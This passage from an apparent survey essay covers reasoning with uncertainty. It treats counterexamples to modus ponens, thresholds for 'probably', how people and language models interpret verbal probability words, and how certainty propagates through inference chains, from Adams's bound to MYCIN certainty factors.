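The probability of each conditional is the probability of its final claim given everything in its "if"-clauses. The nested conditional is certain because Anderson is the only Republican left if Reagan loses. The conclusion is improbable because, if Reagan loses, the winner is probably Carter. Nearly all the support for "a Republican will win" came from Reagan's lead, and that support is gone once we suppose he loses.

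The problem would remain even if the polls favored Reagan more strongly. If Reagan's chance were 99%, Carter's 0.99% and Anderson's 0.01%, a Republican victory would be more than 99% likely, but the conclusion would be only 1% likely. Lissia cites a general result by Reuben Stern and Stephan Hartmann, who showed that both premises can have a probability of 0.99 while the conclusion has a probability close to 0.

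The conclusion becomes acceptable if "if A, then B" means only that A is false or B is true (the material conditional). It then amounts to "Reagan or Anderson will win", which has a probability of 0.75. McGee rejects this as an account of English, because nobody who had seen the polls would have accepted "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will". McGee also proves that, under modest assumptions, only the material conditional obeys both modus ponens and exportation, the rule that takes us from "if A and B, then C" to "if A, then if B, then C". Since exportation seems to hold in English, someone who rejects the material reading has to restrict modus ponens.

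Philosophers still disagree about how serious the failure is. McGee later clarified that the examples concern which statements people have good reason to accept, and don't show that modus ponens leads from truths to falsehoods. McGee also sees no problem with the rule for conditionals that don't contain other conditionals. These points narrow the problem, but a reasoner with uncertain premises can only rely on what it has good reason to accept. Holliday and colleagues include a version about basketball teams in their tests of language models.

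If believing a statement means giving it a probability at or above a threshold, a simple conditional can lead from two believed premises to a conclusion below the threshold. Lissia imagines a friend in a restaurant who will order pizza with a probability of 0.4, pasta with 0.4 and roast beef with 0.2, and sets the threshold at 0.6. "He won't have pizza" has a probability of exactly 0.6, so it meets the threshold. "If he doesn't have pizza, he will have pasta", read as a material conditional, is true if he has pizza or pasta, so its probability is 0.8. But the conclusion, "he will have pasta", has a probability of only 0.4, because the doubts about the two premises (0.4 and 0.2) add up.

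### Where is the threshold?

The inference patterns narrow down the threshold for "probably" but don't determine it. The threshold can't be below 0.5, or a statement and its negation could both be probable. A probability of exactly 0.5 can't be enough, for the same reason. Hasan and colleagues count "probably A" as true when the probability of A is at least 0.5, so a fair coin will probably land heads and will probably land tails. This contradicts their own pattern that "probably A" rules out "probably not-A". But "above 0.5", "above 0.6" and "above 0.8" all satisfy the patterns in the table, so the choice among them has to come from how people use the word.

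People's use of words such as "probable" and "likely" seems to vary with the situation. *Talking about probability* (2015) cites experiments by Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells, published in 1998, in which people's willingness to call an event probable or likely depended on how many alternatives they had in mind. Suppose a runner has a 40% chance of winning a race. A spectator may well call a victory likely if the runner has six rivals with a 10% chance each, but would hardly do so if there were a single rival with a 60% chance.

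A threshold that varies with context can account for such judgments, just as the height that counts as "tall" is greater for a basketball player than for a child. *Talking about probability* proposes to derive good thresholds for "probable" in the spirit of recent work on such adjectives. But if the threshold in the race drops below 40%, "the runner will probably win" and "the runner will probably not win" are both true. Either the threshold has to change between those two sentences, or the spectator is comparing the runner with each rival rather than with the whole field. A variable threshold also makes the theory less useful for interpretation, because a reader who sees "probably" in a report may not know which alternatives the writer had in mind.

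Another worry is that people rarely have exact probabilities. A doctor may consider pneumonia more likely than not without being able to choose between 0.6 and 0.7. Yalcin therefore represents a state of information by a set of probability assignments. If the doctor's assignments give pneumonia probabilities from 0.6 to 0.7, "probably pneumonia" holds in all of them and the doctor can accept it. If they range from 0.4 to 0.7, the doctor can accept neither "probably pneumonia" nor its negation. A doctor who then comes to accept "probably pneumonia" discards every assignment that gives pneumonia 0.5 or less. Using sets makes the account more complex, and the ends of the range can be as hard to determine as a single number.

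### Sentences as constraints on credence

A marble is either big or not big, so it is unclear what fact would make "the marble is probably big" true or false. Yalcin, Swanson and the philosopher Sarah Moss hold that such sentences express a constraint on credence, meaning a person's degree of belief, rather than describe a fact. To accept "the marble is probably big" is to have a credence above 0.5 that it is big. Moss's *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary* accordingly treats the meaning of a sentence as a set of probability measures instead of a set of worlds.

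Stephen Toulmin had earlier proposed a related view. According to *Toulmin's modal qualifiers* (Botting, 2018), he thought that a person who says "It will probably rain this evening" guardedly asserts that it will rain. In his view, "probably" indicates how committed the speaker is and adds nothing to the content. This works for simple sentences, but less well for "If the marble is big, then it's likely red", because a person who says this isn't asserting that the marble is red, even guardedly. On the constraint view, the content of this sentence is that the credence in red, given big, is above 0.5.

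The main argument for the constraint view comes from sentences that seem contradictory, such as "the marble is not big and it's probably big". Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, compares them with Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it's raining and I don't believe it". The sentence about rain is strange to assert but easy to suppose, since people are often unaware of the weather. But "Suppose the marble is not big and it's probably big" makes no sense, so "not big" and "probably big" seem to be incompatible. If both described facts, the truth of "probably big" would guarantee that the marble is big, which is absurd.

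The constraint view avoids this result by redefining a valid inference as one where every state of information that accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. A state that rules out "big" gives it a probability of 0, so it can't give it more than 0.5, which explains the contradiction. But a state that gives "big" a probability of 0.7 accepts "probably big" without accepting "big". The definition also explains the marble example, because a state can give red a probability of at most 0.5 overall and more than 0.5 given big, while leaving open that the marble is big.

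The view that "probably" expresses a credence rather than describing a fact is harder to reconcile with how people talk about knowledge. They say things like "John knows that the marble is probably big", and what people know is normally a fact. Yalcin accepts that a person who agrees with this sentence is partly expressing their own credence, so some claims about what others know are not purely factual. Moss concedes that the theory departs from standard accounts, but defends it by the range of linguistic evidence it explains. Some uses of "probably" are still mistaken even if the word doesn't describe a fact. Someone who knows only that 40 of the urn's 100 marbles are red would be wrong to have a credence of 0.6 that the marble drawn is red.

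## Certainty in ordinary words, and how models read them

Doctors, lawyers and intelligence analysts usually write "probably" without ranking possibilities or calculating probabilities. The third approach to degrees of certainty leaves such words as they are and relies on readers to understand them as they would in conversation. Its main practical advantage is that almost all hedged text is already written this way. A program that reasons with rankings or probabilities must first translate a radiologist's "possibly" into one of these, and it can get the degree of certainty wrong when it does.

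Words also suit evidence that is too thin to support a number. Ulmer and colleagues note that hedges help speakers approximate their confidence. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for fellow CIA analysts, Kent (1964) describes an officer reporting on aerial photographs of a new airfield. The officer calls it "almost certainly" military because only military aircraft are on it, and Kent puts that judgment at about 90%. The officer adds that the country will "possibly" lengthen the runways. The country's leaders may not have decided yet, so any percentage would be a guess. In such cases Kent recommends writing "possible" and giving no odds.

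Even a defensible number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first drew up a chart that gave eleven phrases eleven different odds. They abandoned it because their information did not justify such fine distinctions and words could not convey them to a reader. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", also objected to the simpler chart that followed. One complained that artificial definitions gave language a "bogus precision". The poets also pointed out that many readers take away only a general idea, however carefully the writer chooses each term, which Kent admitted and deplored.

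Brun and Teigen (1988) and Erev and Cohen (1990) found that people on average prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. Beyth-Marom (1982) had suggested that one reason people prefer to use words is that it is hard to check whether a "probably" was accurate.

### What people mean by the words

Kent became interested in these words because of a misunderstanding. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. The chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, who had read the estimate closely, had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

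Kent's remedy was a scale with five grades between impossibility and certainty, each with a range of odds and a list of synonyms. Two later surveys let us compare the scale with how people understand such words. *Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2019) asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, to give a percentage for each phrase. For *CAPphrase*, Kucharski asked more than 5,000 people about 19 phrases in an online quiz and released the answers in 2026. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the medians and spreads of those answers.

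| Phrase | Kent's scale | Fagen-Ulmschneider: median (middle 50% of answers) | Kucharski: median (middle 80% of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% (87–99) | 95% (90–98) | 95% (90–99) |
| Highly likely | 93% (87–99) | 90% (80–95) | 90% (75–95) |
| Probable | 75% (63–87) | 70% (60–75) | 75% (60–85) |
| Likely | 75% (63–87) | 70% (65–75) | 75% (60–85) |
| About even | 50% (40–60) | 50% (50–50) | 50% (50–50) |
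| Unlikely | 30% (20–40) | 20% (10–30) | 20% (5–30) |
| Improbable | 30% (20–40) | 10% (5–22.5) | 10% (1–30) |
| Might happen | no odds | not asked | 40% (15–60) |

The medians above 50% are close to the values Kent proposed decades earlier, but those below 50% differ. Kent treated "unlikely" and "improbable" as synonyms of "probably not", at about 30%, whereas the typical respondent today puts "unlikely" at 20% and "improbable" at 10%.

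Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the average numerical values given to 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly, despite differences in the people, the instructions and the format of the questions. But individuals can disagree a lot even when the averages are stable. Two groups can both average 73% for "likely" while some members of each mean 60% and others 85%, so a reader who relies on the average can misjudge what the writer of a single report meant.

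Mosteller and Youtz also found, as a rough rule, that adding "very" or a negative prefix halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from the top, then "very likely" means 85% and "unlikely" means 15%, each 15 points from its end of the scale. "Likely" and "unlikely" then add up to 85% instead of 100%, so opposites don't mirror each other. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, by Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, reports an experiment with a similar result, in which positive expressions were generally closer to 50% than their negatives. A program that replaces "not likely" with one minus the value of "likely" will therefore be somewhat off if the writer meant "unlikely".

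The probability people assign to a phrase also depends on the event it describes. In experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common and, among equally common events, when the consequences were more severe. So "a slight chance of a rash" and "a slight chance of a stroke" may convey different probabilities even if the doctor has the same figure in mind.

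Official definitions have a limited effect on how people read these phrases. Fagen-Ulmschneider recounts a study of 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's scale but did not use it when reading sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British intelligence defines "realistic possibility" as a 40–50% chance. The median answer in the quiz was 60%, and the middle 80% of answers ran from 25% to 80%, the widest spread of any phrase. Kent found almost the same range for "serious possibility" in 1951.

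### Why "possible" has no stable value

"Possible" was the notable exception in the synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz, because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Kent had described two of these meanings. The first covers everything that is neither certain nor impossible. In this sense, it is possible that any of ten horses will win a race, however slim its chances. The second is a low grade of probability, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%, as in the sequence "certain, probable, possible".

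The first meaning is that of the operator ◇, which does not express degrees of likelihood. Someone who understands the word this way and has to give a number may well choose 50%, having no reason to go higher or lower. Someone who has the second meaning in mind will choose a low number. Surveys show answers clustering near zero and near 50%. The average in Mosteller and Youtz's data, about 37%, falls between the two clusters and may describe hardly anyone's usage.

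Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for the first meaning, which expresses no odds, so he banned modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct" that imply higher odds. People still use them. When a machine reasons from "possibly due to COPD", it is therefore safest to keep the word "possibly", because assigning any number would settle a question that the radiologist left open.

### A phrase as a distribution

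A numerical scale can also represent how vague a phrase is. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), Wang, Lam and colleagues argue that a single figure is misleading because a person who says "high confidence" usually means a range, perhaps 80–100%, and because different people understand the same phrase differently. They therefore assign each phrase a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1, which they can fit to surveys of how radiologists or the public understand it.

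Their example for "maybe" is the distribution Beta(2, 2), whose density at a probability p is 6p(1 − p). The density peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. About 30% of the distribution lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and about 69% between 0.25 and 0.75. So "maybe" most plausibly means a probability near 0.5, but 0.3 would not be very surprising. "Likely" would peak at a higher probability, and the two curves would overlap.

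Wang and colleagues use these curves to measure calibration. They count each "maybe" partly toward 0.3, partly toward 0.5 and so on, in proportion to the height of the curve, whereas a point value would make every "maybe" a prediction of 0.5. Their method can then generate recommendations for changes in wording, such as replacing a certain share of a radiologist's uses of "likely" with "maybe".

The measure treats vagueness itself as a kind of error, which someone who values hedged words for their vagueness would not accept. Suppose a radiologist only ever writes "maybe pneumonia", and half of those patients have it. If "maybe" is read as a single probability of 0.5, the calibration error is zero. If it is read as Beta(2, 2), the error is about 0.19, because the measure compares the observed rate of 0.5 with every value that "maybe" covers. Beta distributions also fit "possible" poorly. They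 can have one peak in the middle or rise toward both ends, but they can't have one peak near zero and another near 0.5. A mixture of two curves could, but it would have more parameters to estimate.

### Whether models keep the words apart

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) ran the equivalent of these surveys on 19 language models, from small ones such as Llama3-8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model eleven expressions one at a time, without a surrounding sentence, and asked for the probability as a whole number from 0 to 100. They repeated each question ten times and compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

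On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do. They also agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models differed most from people on "possible", which they put at about 51 and people at about 37. One would expect an answer of 51 from a reader who takes the word in Kent's first sense. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied hedges on models' own answers and likewise reported that "possible" often goes with much less uncertainty in models than in people.

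The models also rated the other non-extreme words somewhat higher than people do. A model that reads "pneumonia is unlikely" would thus take the doctor to consider pneumonia a little more probable than most human readers would. The shift seemed larger for negative words, but only by about 2 points on average, and Petridis and colleagues regard that difference as suggestive. Because the shift affects both members of a pair of opposites, it brings their sum closer to 100:

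| Pair of opposites | Older human averages, sum | Kucharski's quiz, sum | 19 models, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" and "likely" | 85 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| "Improbable" and "probable" | 84 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| "Very unlikely" and "very likely" | 93 | 94.5 (with "highly" for "very") | 95.7 |

The human averages that Petridis and colleagues use date from 1990 or earlier. When the models are compared with people who took the quiz in 2026 instead, the gap between models and people shrinks by more than half for "unlikely" and "likely", but hardly at all for "improbable" and "probable". The age of the data probably doesn't explain the gap for "possible" either, since people in the quiz put "could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" at a median of 40%.

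A model can give sensible numbers for words and still use the words inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues therefore also tested the models in both directions:

1. They picked a number from 0 to 100 at random and asked the model for a word or short phrase that describes this probability.
2. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number.
3. They recorded the distance between the two numbers.

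Some error is unavoidable because people and models use a limited number of phrases. If a model's phrases correspond to 25, 50, 75 and 95, the closest it can come to expressing 43 is 50. A model that uses k different values has an average error of at least 25/k points. One that ignores the question and always answers 50 has an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Distinct values | Lowest possible error | Actual average error |
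|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.47 | 4.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.67 | 8.98 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

The large models recovered the original number to within 4 to 8 points, close enough to distinguish "unlikely", "about even" and "likely". Four small models did worse than always answering 50, and Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Within the GPT-5 family, the error grew steadily as the models got smaller. An application that uses a small model to save money can therefore lose distinctions that a larger model from the same company would keep.

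Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent across trials but did not remove the upward shift. For "possible", several of the stronger models became less consistent when asked to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues think the explanations may bring out both meanings of the word, though they did not test for two clusters of answers. Other failures were unrelated to ambiguity. When asked about "certain" and "almost certain", GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how likely the wording of the prompt was to occur in ordinary text. In one trial it answered 1 out of 100 for "almost certain".

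The results of a study in the journal *NPJ Complexity* were less favorable. One of its researchers reports in Fortune (2026) that models often interpret words such as "maybe", "probably" and "almost certain" differently from people. Both findings can be right, since a model can rank the words in the same order as people do and still give individual words quite different values. Much also depends on which people the model is compared with. In an earlier comparison by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4's readings in Chinese contexts differed from those of Americans. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, point out that this may be because "probable" and "very likely" mean different things in the two languages.

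### When the model disagrees with the speaker

Most hedges a model reads express someone else's certainty. If Maria thinks it likely that the capital of Peru is Quito, a reader who knows the capital is Lima should still report her stated certainty as high. Belem, Kelly and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They first showed 94 people sentences that nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable the speaker considered the statement. They then gave ten models the same task with the same 14 expressions.

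On these uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models matched the human answers better than the average individual did. This is partly because the score is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model. That favors always choosing the most common answer, and models' answers vary less than people's. But the average errors show a similar pattern. GPT-4's mean for each expression was about 4.6 points from the human mean, compared with 8.9 points for an individual person.

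The models did worse when the statements were simple facts or falsehoods. For the six best models, the average reading of the same hedges was 7 points lower when the statement was false. The gap was much larger for some words, reaching 49.5 points for "possible". People showed a far smaller difference. With 400 further statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models again gave significantly different readings for true and false statements, and Llama3 (70B)'s readings differed by about 17 points. It makes sense that the gap was largest for the vaguest word, because a word that conveys little about the odds leaves more room for the reader's own opinion.

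Belem, Kelly and colleagues also show how this can affect ordinary writing. In June 2024, they asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure. In one, scientists considered it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and in the other, "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first claim, but for the second it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline could be defended as a reasonable precaution against spreading a medical falsehood. That defense doesn't apply to the numerical test, where the question was only what the speaker believed.

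These models are now old, but a related weakness persists in newer ones. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests whether ten models confirm that someone holds a belief they have just stated, which a model should do whether or not the belief is true. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones when the person "vaguely remembered" the claim, and 49 points higher when the person was "certain" of it. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points higher for false claims.

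When the person gave their confidence as a number between 0% and 80%, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time, and typically more than 90%, on both true and false claims. At 100%, accuracy on false claims fell by 18% to 48%, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed. The models also had trouble with some verbal hedges, but not with a stated 60%. Because the test requires models to choose between answers rather than give a percentage, it can't show whether the 49.5-point gap for "possible" has shrunk. It does show that models can still confuse what a speaker believes with what is true, and that wording affects how often they do.

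### A lexicon without inferences

Word-to-number tests show that a model associates each expression with an approximate value, but not that it uses those values when it reasons. A model could assign 40 to "might" and 70 to "probably", convert those numbers back to the same words, and still accept the invalid inference "the tenant might have left, so the tenant probably left". It could also accept that two things are probably both true because each of them is probable. Hasan and colleagues' questions about probability operators test for such errors directly. Combining several hedges in one chain of reasoning is a further skill.

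A poor lexicon doesn't rule out good reasoning either, because a reasoner can compare likelihoods and link several comparisons together without using numbers. Petridis and colleagues left such comparisons out of their test. "More likely" has no single value for a model to report, since it can describe a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%.

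## How much certainty should survive a chain of inferences

Suppose a batch of vaccine passes through ten depots on its way to a hospital and spoils if it gets warm in any of them. For each depot, the hospital's pharmacist is 0.95 certain that the staff kept the batch cold. How certain should the pharmacist be that it stayed cold in all ten? The conclusion follows from the ten premises and needs every one. The usual rules for carrying certainty from premises to a conclusion give three different answers, 0.5, 0.60 and 0.95, and the pharmacist might use the batch given one answer and throw it away given another.

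### The least that a valid argument guarantees

The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be. The uncertainty of a statement A, written u(A), is one minus its probability, so it is 0.05 for each premise about a depot. Adams's central result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits originally to Patrick Suppes, is that the conclusion C is at most as uncertain as all the premises added together:

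u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

Ten uncertainties of 0.05 add up to 0.5, so the probability that the batch stayed cold is at least 0.5. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof:

1. If A entails C, then C is true in every case in which A is true, so C is at least as probable as A.
2. Joining several premises with "and" turns them into a single premise.
3. "A and B" is false only if A is false or B is false. The probability of this is at most u(A) + u(B), since the sum counts the cases in which both are false twice.
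4. Adding the remaining premises one at a time extends the result to any number of them.

Edgington illustrates the third step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. If both lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if A has a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

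The guarantee depends on the premises entailing the conclusion. Suppose it is 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Then it is at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But suppose instead that it is 90% likely that Mary will beat John at tennis, and 80% likely that John will beat Sue. Nothing follows about a match between Mary and Sue, because Sue may beat Mary even if both predictions come true.

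Sometimes the conclusion is exactly as uncertain as the formula allows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a supplier sent a faulty thermostat to one of the ten depots, each equally likely to have received it. Each depot then has a 5% chance of having let the batch get warm, but at most one can have done so. The probability that all ten kept it cold is therefore exactly 50%.

The guarantee weakens with every premise the conclusion needs. Adams and Levine point out in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if each premise has an uncertainty of ε, the guarantee disappears at 1/ε premises. If there are twenty depots and each is 95% likely to have kept the batch cold, the batch could still be certain to have spoiled. The lottery paradox is an extreme case of this.

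Conclusions that can stay true when a few premises are false keep much more certainty. In an example from Adams and Levine, a survey lists 1,000 people as Democrats, and each entry has a 0.02 chance of being wrong. The conclusion that all 1,000 are Democrats has no guaranteed probability, because the uncertainties add up to 20. But the conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.2. It is false only if at least 100 entries are wrong, and since the expected number is 20, the probability of that is at most 20/100.

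The encyclopedia entry explains a general version of this improvement. If a conclusion needs premise p and at least one of q and r, the uncertainties of q and r count only half, because the conclusion still follows if either one is false. If u(p) is 1/11 and the other two uncertainties are 2/11 each, the limit on the conclusion's uncertainty falls from 5/11 to 3/11. Premises that the conclusion doesn't need at all don't affect the limit.

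### Independent and shared doubts

If the depots have separate staff and equipment, so that a failure at one doesn't change the chance of a failure at another, the probabilities multiply. The probability that the batch stayed cold is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Independence is a further assumption about the world. Adams and Levine call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is logically valid but its premises make the conclusion probable only given such an assumption.

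Failures can also have a common cause. If all ten depots draw power from the same grid, and the only danger is a 5% chance that it failed, then either all of them kept the batch cold or none did. The probability that it stayed cold all the way is then 0.95. A formula in Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* confirms that 0.5 and 0.95 are the extremes for ten such premises. The range is much narrower for short arguments:

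| Needed premises, each 0.95 certain | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Wallmann and Kleiter call the widening of this range "degradation". They conclude that probability logic alone is a weak basis for decisions and needs additional principles. The pharmacist would benefit most from knowing how the depots depend on each other, such as whether they share a power supply.

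### The weakest link

Touazi, Cayrol and Dubois trace another rule to Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle, who held that a chain of reasoning is as valid as its weakest link. Possibilistic logic, a modern system, uses this rule. In *Possibilistic logic*, Dubois, Lang and Prade give each statement a minimum degree of certainty, which is either a number between 0 and 1 or a position on some other ordered scale. A conclusion gets the lowest value among the premises used to derive it. If every premise is at 0.95, the conclusion is also at 0.95, however many premises there are.

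This makes sense because the numbers are not probabilities. Possibilistic logic starts from ranked worlds and gives each a degree of possibility, from 0 for an impossible world to 1 for a wholly unsurprising one. A statement is as possible as the most possible world in which it is true, and its certainty is one minus the possibility of its negation. In the vaccine example, the calculation runs as follows:

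1. For each depot, the most possible world in which the batch got warm there has a possibility of 0.05.
2. The most possible world in which it got warm anywhere is one of these, so its possibility is also 0.05.
3. The certainty that the batch stayed cold is therefore 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

Extra ways a conclusion could be false reduce its certainty only if one of them is more plausible than those already considered. Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory works similarly but uses whole numbers for degrees of disbelief. Worlds that a person does not disbelieve have rank 0, and more far-fetched worlds have higher ranks. The firmness of a belief is the rank of the least far-fetched world in which it is false, so a belief that several claims are all true is only as firm as the belief in the least firmly believed claim.

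Spohn's ranks behave roughly like orders of magnitude of probability. When one premise is much more uncertain than the rest, the weakest-link rule is a good approximation even for probabilities. If one premise has an uncertainty of 0.1 and nine others have uncertainties of 0.0001, Adams's bound guarantees a probability of at least 0.8991, while the weakest-link rule gives 0.9. The two differ greatly only when many premises are about equally uncertain, as with the ten depots.

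A fair lottery shows why the numbers in possibilistic logic can't come from frequencies. The theory requires at least one world to have a possibility of 1. Since no ticket is more likely to win than any other, every ticket's victory gets a possibility of 1, and the certainty that ticket 1 will lose is 0. Someone who reasons this way avoids the lottery paradox but also ignores that ticket 1 will almost certainly lose. Dubois and colleagues designed their logic for incomplete and partly inconsistent knowledge, such as an expert's opinion that some rules are more reliable than others. If the pharmacist's 0.95 comes from records of past deliveries, the weakest-link rule is correct only if the depots fail together.

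### When the conditional is only probable

In the vaccine example, the step from premises to conclusion is itself certain. Many everyday rules aren't. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that a different batch got warm, and batches that get warm spoil in 70% of cases. Wallmann and Kleiter show that if A has a probability of a, and B has a probability of b given A, then the probability of B lies between ab and ab + 1 − a. Here the range is 0.49 to 0.79:

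1. The batch got warm and spoiled with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
2. The batch stayed cold with a probability of 0.3, and the premises contain no information about how often cold batches spoil.
3. If cold batches never spoil, the total is 0.49. If they always spoil, it is 0.49 + 0.3 = 0.79.

If the conditional were certain, the range would be 0.7 to 1, so the conclusion would be at least as probable as the premise. With the uncertain conditional, knowing how often cold batches spoil would give an exact probability. If 10% of them do, it is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52.

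The result also depends on what the second 0.7 measures. If it is the probability of the material conditional, "the batch stayed cold or it spoiled", the probability that the batch spoiled is between 0.4 and 0.7. The minimum comes from Adams's bound, since the two uncertainties of 0.3 add up to 0.6. Adams and Levine left conditional probabilities out of their theorems, but noted that using them can give products instead of sums, which makes conclusions much less uncertain.

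In a longer chain of probable conditionals, multiplying the probabilities gives a minimum probability for the conclusion, even if the steps aren't independent. Suppose the first statement has a probability of 0.95, and each of nine further statements has a probability of 0.95 given the one before. Each step preserves at least 95% of the probability reached so far, so the last statement has a probability of at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This holds only if each conditional probability is based on everything the reasoner already knows.

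### When a conclusion is surer than its premises

A conclusion can also be more certain than any of its premises. Suppose a landlord has a mover's invoice and a final electricity reading, and is 0.7 certain that each is genuine. If either is genuine, the tenant left in May. If the documents are independent, the probability that both are fake is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the probability that the tenant left in May is at least 0.91. A third such document would raise this minimum to 0.973. But if a single forger would have produced either all the documents or none of them, the additional documents add no certainty, and the minimum remains 0.7.

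A conclusion can be more certain than its premise when it claims less. "The tenant left on May 12" might have a probability of 0.6 and "the tenant left in spring" a probability of 0.95, although the second follows from the first. Adams's bound limits only how far certainty can fall. A reasoner who is more certain of a conclusion than of its premise is therefore not always mistaken, but needs separate support for the added certainty.

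### Certainty factors in MYCIN

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan tried to handle both chains and independent support with a few simple formulas. They developed certainty factors for MYCIN, a program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. As Heckerman (2016) explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, experts gave each rule a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should change someone's belief in the hypothesis. For positive factors a and b, the formulas are:

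| Situation | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| One rule's conclusion is the next rule's evidence | ab |
| Two rules support the same hypothesis | a + b − ab |
| A rule requires two uncertain conditions | the rule's own factor times the smaller of a and b |

In Heckerman's example, Mr. Holmes gets a call from Dr. Watson, a practical joker, who says that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. A more reliable neighbor, Mrs. Gibbons, confirms it. Watson's call supports the claim that the alarm is ringing with a factor of 0.5, and Mrs. Gibbons's with 0.9. These combine to 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. The alarm supports a burglary with a factor of 0.99, so the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

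For the vaccine, the result would depend on how a programmer arranged the rules, even if the facts about the depots stayed the same. A single rule with ten conditions, each at 0.95, gives 0.95 if the rule's own factor is 1, while a chain of ten rules at 0.95 gives about 0.60.

A certainty factor is not a probability. Heckerman proved that the formula for combining support follows from probability theory if a positive factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, where the likelihood ratio λ is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2 and Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. For independent evidence the ratios multiply to 20, which gives a combined factor of 19/20, again 0.95. But if the probability that the alarm was ringing was only 0.01 before the calls were considered, they raise the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability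 of about 0.17, even though the combined factor is 0.95.

J. Barclay Adams showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that ranking hypotheses by certainty factor can put them in the wrong order. Evidence that raises the probability of one diagnosis from 0.8 to 0.9 gives it a factor of 0.5, while evidence that raises another from 0.2 to 0.8 gives it 0.75, so the less probable diagnosis ranks first. Using the smaller of two factors for a combination of diagnoses also fails when they exclude each other, because the program can give some support to the patient having both. Adams suspected that MYCIN nevertheless worked well because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple.

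Heckerman's main objection is that the formulas treat each rule in isolation. Suppose Holmes's alarm also reacts to earthquakes, and he hears on the radio that there has been one. The news makes it more likely that the alarm rang, and MYCIN's method would therefore raise the certainty of a burglary too. But a burglary has become less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't solve the problem, because news of an earthquake should have no effect on Holmes's belief in a burglary if nobody has called about an alarm.

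The method also counts the same evidence more than once. After the Chernobyl disaster, someone might have heard from the radio, television and a newspaper that thousands of people had died. The method combines three reports with factors of 0.5 into a factor of 0.875, even if all three journalists relied on the same phone call. Heckerman and Horvitz (1987) argued that uncertain rules can't be as self-contained as logical ones because they interact in this way.

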